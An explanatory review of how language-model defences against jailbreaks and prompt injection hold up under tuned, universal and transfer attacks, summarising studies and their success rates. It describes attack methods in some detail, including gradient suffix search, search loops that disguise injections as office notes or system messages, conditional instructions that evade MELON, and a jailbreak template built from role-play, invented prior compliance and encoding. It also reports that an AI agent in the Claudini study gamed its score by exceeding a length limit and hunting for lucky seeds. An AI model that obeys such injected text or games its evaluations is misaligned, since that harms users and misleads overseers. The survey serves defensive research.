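# Robustness of language model defences to tuned attacks and to rewording

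## What is attacked, what defends it and how success is counted

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Companies use these models to build chatbots and office assistants. They want these products to keep secrets, ignore instructions that strangers have hidden in emails or web pages, and refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. The training and software used for these purposes are the model's defences. People attack these defences out of malice, for profit, or to find faults before someone else does. A defence is robust to the extent that it keeps working under attack.

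Researchers disagree about how to test a defence. The easier way is to run a static attack set, a list of attack inputs fixed before anyone has seen the defence. The harder way is to use a tuned attack (often called an "adaptive attack" in the literature), in which the attacker designs or revises the input to beat one particular defence, using knowledge of it or feedback from it. The two methods can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences with tuned attacks, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Sometimes an attacker can beat a defence just by rewording the same request.

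### What a chat model receives

A chatbot user writes only part of what the model receives. A system prompt comes before the user's message, and in it the company running the application describes the model's job and sets rules. The conversation so far follows, along with any outside data the application has fetched, such as search results, emails or files. Software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers showing where each part came from.

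Some AI companies rank the parts of a model's input by authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, puts OpenAI's own fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, the instructions of developers (the firms that build applications on its models) and those of users. What most writers call the system prompt is usually a developer message in OpenAI's terms. Quoted text and tool output have no authority. If a web page contains an order, the model should treat it as information about the page, unless someone with authority has told it to follow what the page says.

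Training aims for this ranking, but no mechanism inside the model guarantees it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. An instruction in the system prompt and an instruction in a CV differ only in their position and in the markers around them.

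A model refuses a request through the same next-token prediction that produces its other replies. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it assigns a probability p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of these probabilities for its tokens. A model trained only on web text will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of such a request. The fine-tuned model may still contain the harmful material. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described this kind of training as after-the-fact repair of a model that can already produce such material. The paper's attack searched for an input that made an agreeable opening more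 probable than a refusal, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue complying.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

### Jailbreaks, injections and extraction

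A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a harmless example from OpenAI, a developer sets up a maths tutor that may give a ninth-grade pupil hints but never the solution, and the pupil tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. If the model complies, the pupil has jailbroken it. Requests for dangerous help have the same structure, but can lead to more harm if the model complies.

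In a prompt injection, the attacker targets the user by planting instructions in material the model reads, to divert it from the user's task. For example, a user might paste in an article on productivity and ask for a summary to send to colleagues, when the article ends with a postscript containing instructions to search the mailbox for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd postscript and ask whether the user meant to include it. Jailbreakers mostly seek content that could harm the public, as Nasr and colleagues observe, while injections harm particular users, for example by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

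Extraction is an attempt to obtain protected content, meaning text that a model holds but should not reveal, such as a password in its context, its system prompt, or a copyrighted book it has memorised. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a library assistant that it may print any book in full, and a user asks for a whole story about four clever bunnies. The assistant should decline and offer a summary. Extraction overlaps with the other two kinds of attack, since a user can jailbreak a model into revealing a secret and an outsider can plant an instruction that makes the model reveal it.

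### The defences

The simplest defence is to add text to the prompt that separates trusted from untrusted material, or that repeats the user's request after the untrusted part so that the model still follows it. Training the model on attacks takes more resources. Developers generate attack inputs and fine-tune the model to withstand them, hoping that it will also resist attacks it was not trained on.

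A guard model is a separate classifier that screens what goes into the main model or what comes out. When it flags something, the application returns a stock refusal instead. Developers like guard models because they can add one without changing the main model.

Other defences depend on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel and MELON, both examined by Nasr and colleagues, are examples. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the incoming text together with an order to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the detector does not repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it, and the system rejects the text. MELON runs a task twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. A tool call that appears in both runs cannot have come from the user, so MELON treats it as a sign of injection.

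Ordinary software can also limit what a model's output can do, whatever the model has read. David C favours this approach because he doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection. He recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing. A model reading mail from strangers would then have no tool for forwarding mail, so the request in the pasted article's postscript would fail. Such limits do much less against jailbreaks, where the harm usually lies in the text of the answer.

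### What the attacker can see and know

Any test of a defence needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **Full access to the weights** ("white-box"). The attacker can read the model's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output.
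- **Output scores.** The attacker can send any input and see the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens, but nothing inside it.
- **Text only.** The attacker sees the reply and nothing else, which is the position of an ordinary chatbot user.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), a paper on image recognition, considered an attacker who does not know that a detector is in place, one who knows how it was trained but lacks the trained detector itself, and one who knows everything. Security engineers usually plan for a well-informed attacker, following the principle, set out by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should hold even when the enemy knows its design. The principle allows a secret key, because its owner can change it. By that standard, a hidden check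 should still work against an attacker who has read the paper describing it and lacks only the key.

Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker plenty of computing power. They reason that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. They accept that their tests therefore show whether a defence can be broken, but not how hard it would be to break with less computing power.

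### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply the notation. Take n harmful requests P₁ to Pₙ. The attacker applies a transformation τ to each, for example by adding a sentence, and the model L produces a response. A judge J, which may be a person, a rule or another model, compares the response with the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. With one attempt at each request,

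ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ).

If 65 requests out of 100 succeed, the attack success rate (ASR) is 65%. Studies differ in the unit they count. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), for example, divides the number of jailbroken conversations by the number of all conversations. Studies also differ in how they count attempts, and an attacker with a hundred tries per request will score higher than one with a single try.

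The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues complain in their 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when it contains nothing harmful. They also describe a defence that would score perfectly by construction because it uses the judge as its own output filter, blocking every answer the judge would count as a successful attack.

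### The precedent in image recognition

Most of these ideas come from research on image classifiers, networks that label a photograph as, for example, a dog or a bus. An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person doesn't notice, but the classifier labels it differently. An attacker with access to the weights can find one by using the gradient to repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

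Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network produced instead of on plain labels. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another. Within a year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

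Other researchers tried to detect altered images, and Carlini and Wagner tested ten of their proposals. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at the network and detector together, it succeeded 100% of the time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger. Attacks of this sort defeated all ten detectors, though two of them made attacks harder on simple images.

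*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven had looked strong because they spoiled the gradient. The networks were still vulnerable to small changes, but the standard attack could no longer find those changes. Some of these defences passed each picture through a clean-up step that has no usable gradient. To get around this, the attack ran the clean-up as normal but computed the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged, which is nearly true of a step designed to change pictures very little. This and other attacks beat six of the seven defences completely and one in part. Adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating fresh attacks against the network while it learns, held up better. One version still labelled 47% of small colour photographs correctly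 under attack, compared with 9% or less for the six beaten defences.

By 2020 nearly everyone proposing a defence tested it with adaptive attacks, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. Researchers had often tested these defences with an attack that broke an earlier one, without working out how to adapt it. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that tuning an attack to a defence cannot be automated. Athalye and colleagues had also pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

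Defending models against adversarial images remains an open problem. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still works in tests but scales badly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Defences with a mathematical guarantee typically cover only the smallest of the changes that a person would not notice.

How well this record predicts whether language-model defences will hold up is debatable. Rando and colleagues expect them to do worse, because the image problem had a precisely defined goal and a limit on the attacker, such as changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range, whereas a jailbreaker may type anything and "harmful" is a matter of judgement. They also report a more hopeful view, that preventing one kind of behaviour in every context may be conceptually simpler than getting every label right. Nasr and colleagues'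 success in breaking twelve defences is evidence against the hopeful view but does not refute it.

### Tuned and universal

Image research also produced the first universal attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would fool a classifier when added to almost any photograph. Their algorithm goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If the current pattern fails to fool the classifier on a picture, the algorithm adds the smallest change that would make the pattern succeed, then trims the total to keep it faint. A pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, changed the label of 77.8% of pictures not used to compute it, and more than 53% on each of five other networks.

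They also tried to defend another network by training it further on pictures carrying such patterns. This lowered its fooling rate from 93.7%, but only to 76.2% once they had computed a new pattern for the retrained network. The new pattern was universal, because it worked across most pictures, and also tuned, because they had made it to beat that particular network after its retraining. An attack can be both, though people often speak of the two as opposites, because "tuned" describes whether the attacker adjusted the attack to its target and "universal" describes how widely it works.

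| | Made for one image or request | Works across many images or requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuned to the target** | An altered digit that Carlini and Wagner computed against a network and its detector together | The pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recomputed for the retrained network |
| **Not tuned to the target** | An altered digit computed for an unprotected network, then shown to one with a detector | The suffix that Zou and colleagues found on open models, then sent to GPT-4 |

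The suffix in the last cell is a string of tokens that the attacker appends to a request. Zou and colleagues used the gradients of small models with publicly downloadable weights to search for one suffix that would work on many requests. The suffix was tuned against those models, and it became a transfer attack when it was sent to a commercial chatbot. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for an attack that is optimised on a model the attacker can access and then used on a different one.

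A "universal" attack may work across many requests, models or defences, and it can be broad in one of these respects but narrow in another. In tests on 2023 chatbots, the prompts that Zou and colleagues produced succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 2.1% of the time against Claude.

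## How an attack is tuned to one defence

Tuning an attack is mostly trial and error. The attacker sends an input to the defended system, reads the output, changes the input and tries again. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025; first released in 2024) describes a simple version. The attack puts a harmful request into a prepared template and adds a suffix of 25 tokens. A program then changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at random, and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to open its reply with "Sure". On Llama-2-Chat-7B, a 2023 model, the template alone succeeded with none of fifty requests. Adding the random changes raised this to half. Starting from a suffix already found for an easier request raised it to all fifty.

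With adjustments for each model, the same approach reached a 100% success rate on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and other leading models of the time. Anthropic's Claude models did not reveal token probabilities, so the program could not measure whether a swap helped. For these models, Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly used a feature of Anthropic's programming interface that let a user write the opening words of the model's reply. Companies have since replaced all these models, but later attackers still look for the particular weaknesses of each system they target.

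### Four steps, repeated

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks of this kind as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each by running it against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next batch.

In one task from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs for testing prompt injection, a user asks an AI agent (a model that can operate tools such as email) who is coming to an event. The attacker can write in the event's description, and wants the agent to send a stranger an email containing only a friendly greeting. The attacker might first try a blunt order to send the email. If the agent ignores it and remarks that the description contains a suspicious instruction, the attacker learns that the order stood out, and can word the next attempt as a routine part of looking up the guests.

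Most of the difficulty is in scoring the attempts. If the score records only success or failure, the attacker is guessing at random until an attempt succeeds. Attackers therefore want a score that starts to rise before the attack works, such as the probability the model assigns to "Sure" in the 2024 experiments.

Such a score can also mislead. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, their attacking model earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This revealed little about the defence, because language models tend to echo repeated text anyway. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

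### Gradients, reinforcement learning, search and people

The gradient version needs full access to the model's weights. The attacker chooses a target reply of tokens t₁ to t_T, such as an agreeable opening or a command to use a tool, and looks for a suffix x that minimises the loss

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the target. The program uses gradients to find token swaps that should lower the loss, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token suffix. It is also unreliable, because text changes in whole tokens and a small change of wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues used GCG on only one of the twelve defences they tested, and they recommend methods that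 work on the text directly.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a second language model writes the attacks. Nasr and colleagues gave this model the methods section of the paper describing each defence. It proposed an input, received the reply and a score, and tried again, making five attempts per session across 32 sessions for each goal. The training algorithm then adjusted the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores depended on the probability the target model assigned to the desired text, so the attacker needed access to those probabilities as well as the replies. Against Data Sentinel, which checks incoming text with a secret key, the attacker failed at first. Midway through training it found a few inputs that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into one that worked fully. It improved more steadily against other defences.

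The search version keeps a pool of past attempts instead of updating the attacking model's weights. At each step, a program picks some of these attempts, including the best so far, and prompts a language model (here, Gemini 2.5 Pro) to write improved versions. Another model scores each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the target's response. The program stores the best attempt of each length and type so that the pool stays varied after an early success. The attack can work using only the target's visible behaviour.

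People can run the same loop by typing messages to the model. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked four defences built on Llama 3 8B, with up to 30 minutes for each attempt at a harmful request. The testers saw only the model's replies, but could carry on a conversation over several turns. Against a defence called LAT, they succeeded with 75.4% of requests, compared with 10.0% for six automated attacks combined. Against the method behind Circuit Breakers, a defence that alters a model's internal activations, the figures were 51.7% and 8.3%. Successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

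Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing human and automated attacks. The automated attacks had one turn, used default settings and were not adapted to the defences, so human ingenuity explains only part of the gap.

### Twelve defences under tuned attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their results in October 2025, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. For each defence, they chose the version of the loop they thought most likely to work. The table lists the defences that have a low or static figure to compare with the tuned one. The figures for the four filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, and those for MELON come from tests with Llama 3.3 70B.

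| Family | Defence | Original or static ASR | Tuned ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added prompt text | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 5.4% (best of the six automated attacks run by Li and colleagues) | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Guard model | Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% |
| Guard model | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
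| Guard model | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Guard model | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Secret check | MELON | 23% | 76% without knowledge of the defence, 95% with it |

The other three defences, RPO, StruQ and Data Sentinel, did no better. RPO adds protective text that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks. It let through 98% of attacks generated with reinforcement learning and 96% of those generated with gradients. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to evade the detector and also make the model do a different task, such as sorting spam when the user had asked about the mood of a text. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

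Each family rests on an assumption about what attacks look like, and the loop found inputs for which the assumption was false.

Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, are both based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from what the user wants. Many successful injections instead presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to take before it could complete the user's task. Reminding the model of the user's task does not help against this. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and without them.

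Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are defences that train models on examples of attacks. Their designers assumed that the resistance would carry over to new attacks, but little of it did. In most attempts the attacking model got through by writing text that looked like a system message. Image researchers had already found that such training helps mainly when it keeps generating new attacks.

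Guard models depend on harmful text looking different from harmless text. The search produced injections that read like office notes, for example a reminder that company policy requires a log entry whenever someone moves a meeting. Many real notes contain similar reminders, so a filter strict enough to catch the fake ones would also block many real ones, as these filters already did. PIGuard scored better against attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with it, compared with 74% with no defence. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for filters, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

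Attacks also got past the secret checks in Data Sentinel and MELON. The successful attack on Data Sentinel kept the form of the task but redefined its terms, so the detector still repeated its secret key. An injection escapes MELON if it triggers an action in the normal run but not in the second run, where the model only has to summarise. The search found such injections by chance 76% of the time. Once the attacking model had the details of MELON, it soon began writing conditional instructions for the agent to do one thing when summarising and another otherwise.

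An attack's success also depends on the model behind the defence. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so the model would have seemed immune in a test that used only the static template. The search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model, 71% with MELON, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The last two are the search's lowest results in the study. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the figures for GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

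### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It offered 40 challenges in AgentDojo, covering ten models and five defences, and participants beat every challenge. They typed an injection, watched the agent reason and use its tools, and learned at once whether they had succeeded. Nobody told them which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Shorter injections earned more points, which gave people a reason to keep improving an attack that already worked.

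On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries for each. The static attack succeeded in none. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, but up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search had a single run with no restart. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result shows that a large group of people finds attacks that one run of a program misses, but it is much weaker evidence that a skilled person does better than a program.

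Most individual submissions failed. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% on the same task without MELON. MELON made each attempt far less likely to succeed, but some attempts still worked. Other defences did not lower the success rate. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded, compared with 28.8% without it. Spotlighting probably did not make the model weaker, since different people may have sent the submissions at different stages of practice, but nothing in the figures suggests that it helped.

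### How much the tuning adds

A tuned attack is usually newer than a static one, uses more computing power and takes account of the defence. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of taking account of the defence. They tested eight defences on 100 cases in which an agent encounters a planted instruction, using two small models from before 2025, Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence.

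Without any defence, the plain injections succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Most defences lowered these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. Tuned attacks then succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence, on each agent where that defence could run.

The tuning consisted of changing what the gradient method optimised. To beat a detector, Zhan and colleagues added a second term to the loss,

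L = α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect,

where L_attack is low when the agent obeys the injection, L_detect is low when the detector calls the text harmless, and α sets the balance between them. One detector had caught 61% of the plain injections. It caught 1% of the tuned ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

Another defence blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. Ordinary GCG strings look like gibberish, and this filter caught 65% of them. Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that builds the string from left to right out of plausible words, and the filter then caught about 1%. A third defence paraphrases incoming text, which scrambles the attack string. To get past it, they optimised a second string to make the paraphrasing model reproduce the first one intact.

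For the last two defences, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings that they had optimised with the same access to the agent but with no defence in place:

| Defence | Agent | Optimised without the defence | Tuned to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewriting | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewriting | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

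The attacker in the third column already has the weights and the gradients, so the difference between the columns comes mainly from tuning the attack to the defence. Zhan and colleagues also tried every attack on every defence, and in most cases the attack tuned to a defence did best against it.

The attacks steered only the agent's first action after it read the planted text, which was a clear weakness. Stealing data took two actions, one to fetch the data and one to send it out, and the tuned strings helped much less with the second. Zhan and colleagues also attacked each defence separately, and they note that several detectors together might have caught more.

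### A newer comparison and a proposed defence

He, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) repeated the comparison of static and tuned attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They ran five static and six tuned attacks on AgentDojo. The tuned attackers saw how the agent behaved but had no access to its weights. For each defence, the table gives the success rates of the best static and best tuned attacks, and the average over the six tuned attacks. RETA is the defence the paper proposes.

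| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Best static attack | Best tuned attack | Average tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 33.8% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
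| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% | 2.9% |

PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign looked strongest against static attacks, and all three did much worse against tuned ones. PIGuard fell furthest, to 50%. Averaged over the seven existing defences, the best attack's success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%.

Part of this rise could come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the tuned ones on only 40, which they picked because the undefended model was vulnerable there. As a rough check, the average attack success rate against the undefended model was 33.3% for static attacks and 32.1% for tuned ones, so the switch to harder cases and different attacks did not raise the average by itself. With PIGuard, the average rose from 3.3% to 33.8%, about the same as with no defence, so on average PIGuard gave no protection against the tuned attacks.

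He and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. First, existing defences check whether a text looks or behaves like a known injection, and an attacker can change how an injection looks while keeping its aim. Second, when another model generates the attacks used for training, it tends to find one trick that works and repeat it. In a trial run, that model's successful attacks clustered around two templates. A defender trained on them became slightly more vulnerable to one unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

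RETA addresses both. Before each use of a tool, the model must write out whether the action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot alter. Training first rewards an attacking model for injections that work, with a further reward if their strategy differs from those already collected. It then trains the defending model on the collected attacks, rewarding it for refusing the injected task, finishing the user's task and reasoning properly about the difference between the two tasks.

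The most successful tuned attack on RETA worked in 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate was 3.75%. Without an attack, the RETA agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, close to the undefended model's 61.9%. Under tuned attack, it completed the user's task 55.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign, because it sometimes treated information it needed as suspect. In some cases where the defence failed, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but then carried it out.

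These are good results, but the attackers were fairly weak. The search attack had 200 attempts per case, compared with 800 in Nasr and colleagues' study, two of the others had 80, and there were no human attackers. This could matter a lot, since MetaSecAlign's worst result here was 25%, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against it on a larger model with a stronger attacker. RETA has not yet had an independent test of that kind.

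### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

In all the work above, people wrote the algorithm that ran the loop. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to write it. The agents received more than 30 published gradient-based methods with their results, then wrote and tested new ones without human help. All these methods need access to the target's weights.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guard model from OpenAI. The test used 40 requests that the agent had not seen, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method got the guard to pass 48% of them. The best methods from two separate runs of the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, got it to pass 75% and 80%.

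The other target was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, which the attacks tried to make print a single fixed word instead of its answer. The best agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best existing method, with its settings tuned automatically, succeeded in 82%. The agents had developed their methods on three unrelated models, where the task was to make the model output random strings of tokens. The algorithm was therefore general, though each attack string was still optimised against MetaSecAlign itself.

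The agents made most of their gains by combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. They did far worse when they started with only GCG and an internet connection. They also sometimes cheated. In one run, after about 95 attempts, the agent began lengthening the suffix beyond the permitted limit and searching for lucky random seeds, which improved its score in development but not on the unseen requests.

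### Budgets, feedback and what the figures can be compared with

Someone defending a real product might object that these attackers have too many advantages. They can try hundreds of times without getting banned, they see how the target responds, and some have access to its weights.

The objection is a fair one against the gradient results, because Zhan and colleagues and *Claudini* both assume access that someone attacking a closed commercial model does not have. Their attacks show that a defence has a weakness, but give little evidence of how soon an outsider would find it.

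That objection is weaker against the search. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries, but successful attacks needed far fewer. The median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 with GPT-5 Mini. These medians leave out the cases where the search failed, so they understate the typical effort, but anyone can make a few dozen attempts. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

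It is harder to judge how much feedback a real attacker would get. A jailbreaker always sees the model's reply. Someone who plants an instruction in an email usually does not see what the recipient's assistant did with it, and certainly does not see a guard model's confidence score, which Nasr and colleagues passed to their search. Such an attacker could practise on their own account if the same product is on public sale, but could not practise on a company's private system.

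*CoER* (2026) gives some idea of how much feedback helps an attacker. It let a trained attacking model make up to three injections against an undefended Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker succeeded in 38.75% of cases with full feedback on earlier attempts and in 29.57% with none, so most of its success came from what it had learned before the attack. Feedback may matter more against a real defence, or in a longer attack that leaves more room to learn from mistakes. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of multi-round attacks, Jain, Hartmann and Li found that the first round alone succeeded 0–1% of the time.

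The attacker's query budget makes a large difference even on the newest models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026, attacks on the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% at the largest budget. A success rate for a tuned attack therefore means little unless the attacker's budget is also given. Some designers of defences now state the budget. *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, specifies an attacker with 200 attempts per case, a written description of the defence and a report of which tool calls it blocked, but no access to the model's internal states.

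The figures also don't rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues warn against using them that way because they followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the tasks, models and attacks differed. Circuit Breakers' 100% and PIGuard's 71%, for example, come from different benchmarks and concern different threats. Even among the filters, a lower figure may only mean that one run of the search got stuck.

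Nasr et al. and He et al. also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so that material cannot add steps to the plan. An injection would be bound to fail against such a system in most of the chosen AgentDojo scenarios, so a test would have shown nothing. But the agent cannot do jobs in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as following the instructions in a colleague's email.

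## Universal attacks and how they compare with tuned ones

Attackers have to start tuning again for each new defence. Someone builds a universal attack once, and anyone can then use it for many different requests, perhaps with no more skill than copying and pasting takes. In the notation for the attack success rate, the transformation τ stays the same while the requests P₁ to Pₙ change.

### Building a template from parts

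Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, which they produced for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests the safeguards of AI models. Of these blocks, 23 carry the request, for example as a missing passage in a document for the model to complete. Another 21 add pressure by giving the model a role to play, inventing earlier exchanges in which it complied, or claiming authority. A further 17 disguise the text by encoding it or turning it into a picture. The last six are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer, such as a request for more detail.

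The maths tutor that may give hints but no solutions is a harmless example. A pupil might give the tutor an answer booklet with one answer missing, tell it that it is the examiner preparing the booklet, write the problem in another language, and then ask for fuller working. This template is universal because none of its parts refers to a particular problem, so the pupil can put any problem in the gap.

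The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways if each attack uses at most one disguise. Most of the blocks came from published papers, code repositories, forums and chat groups. Timm and colleagues rewrote them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, but assumed that the mechanism would still work in new wording.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UniAttack, a system that automatically combines existing attacks into one. It targets products protected by an input filter, a model trained to refuse, and an output check. An attack designed to get past one of these layers often fails at another, so UniAttack starts with at least three attacks that together cover all the layers. A language model condenses each attack to a single sentence, which UniAttack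 keeps if it retains at least half of the original attack's success rate. UniAttack then merges the sentences into one template and rewrites it until it outperforms each of its components in a small trial.

UniAttack sends the finished template to the target as a single message. On eight models with layered defences, its average success rate was between 64.63% and 248.82% higher than those of the attacks it was compared with. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 33% would count as 65%. UniAttack needed 1.01 to 2.81 queries on average to find a weakness, and each success used less than 5% of the tokens the other methods used.

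Wang and colleagues argue for testing with a single message because language models choose their words partly at random, so an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually get an unsafe answer even from a well-trained model. A success after thousands of attempts may reflect persistence, while a success on the first attempt points to a real weakness. This is a good argument if the aim is to understand the model, but someone who wants one dangerous answer does not care whether it came from persistence or a real weakness. UniAttack's single message also relied on earlier attempts, since its developers had run pilot attacks on DeepSeek and Llama 3 models and used the responses to choose and improve the message's parts.

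### Why attacks transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that an attack suffix computed on small open models could also work on closed ones, but it failed badly on Claude. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict which attacks would transfer.

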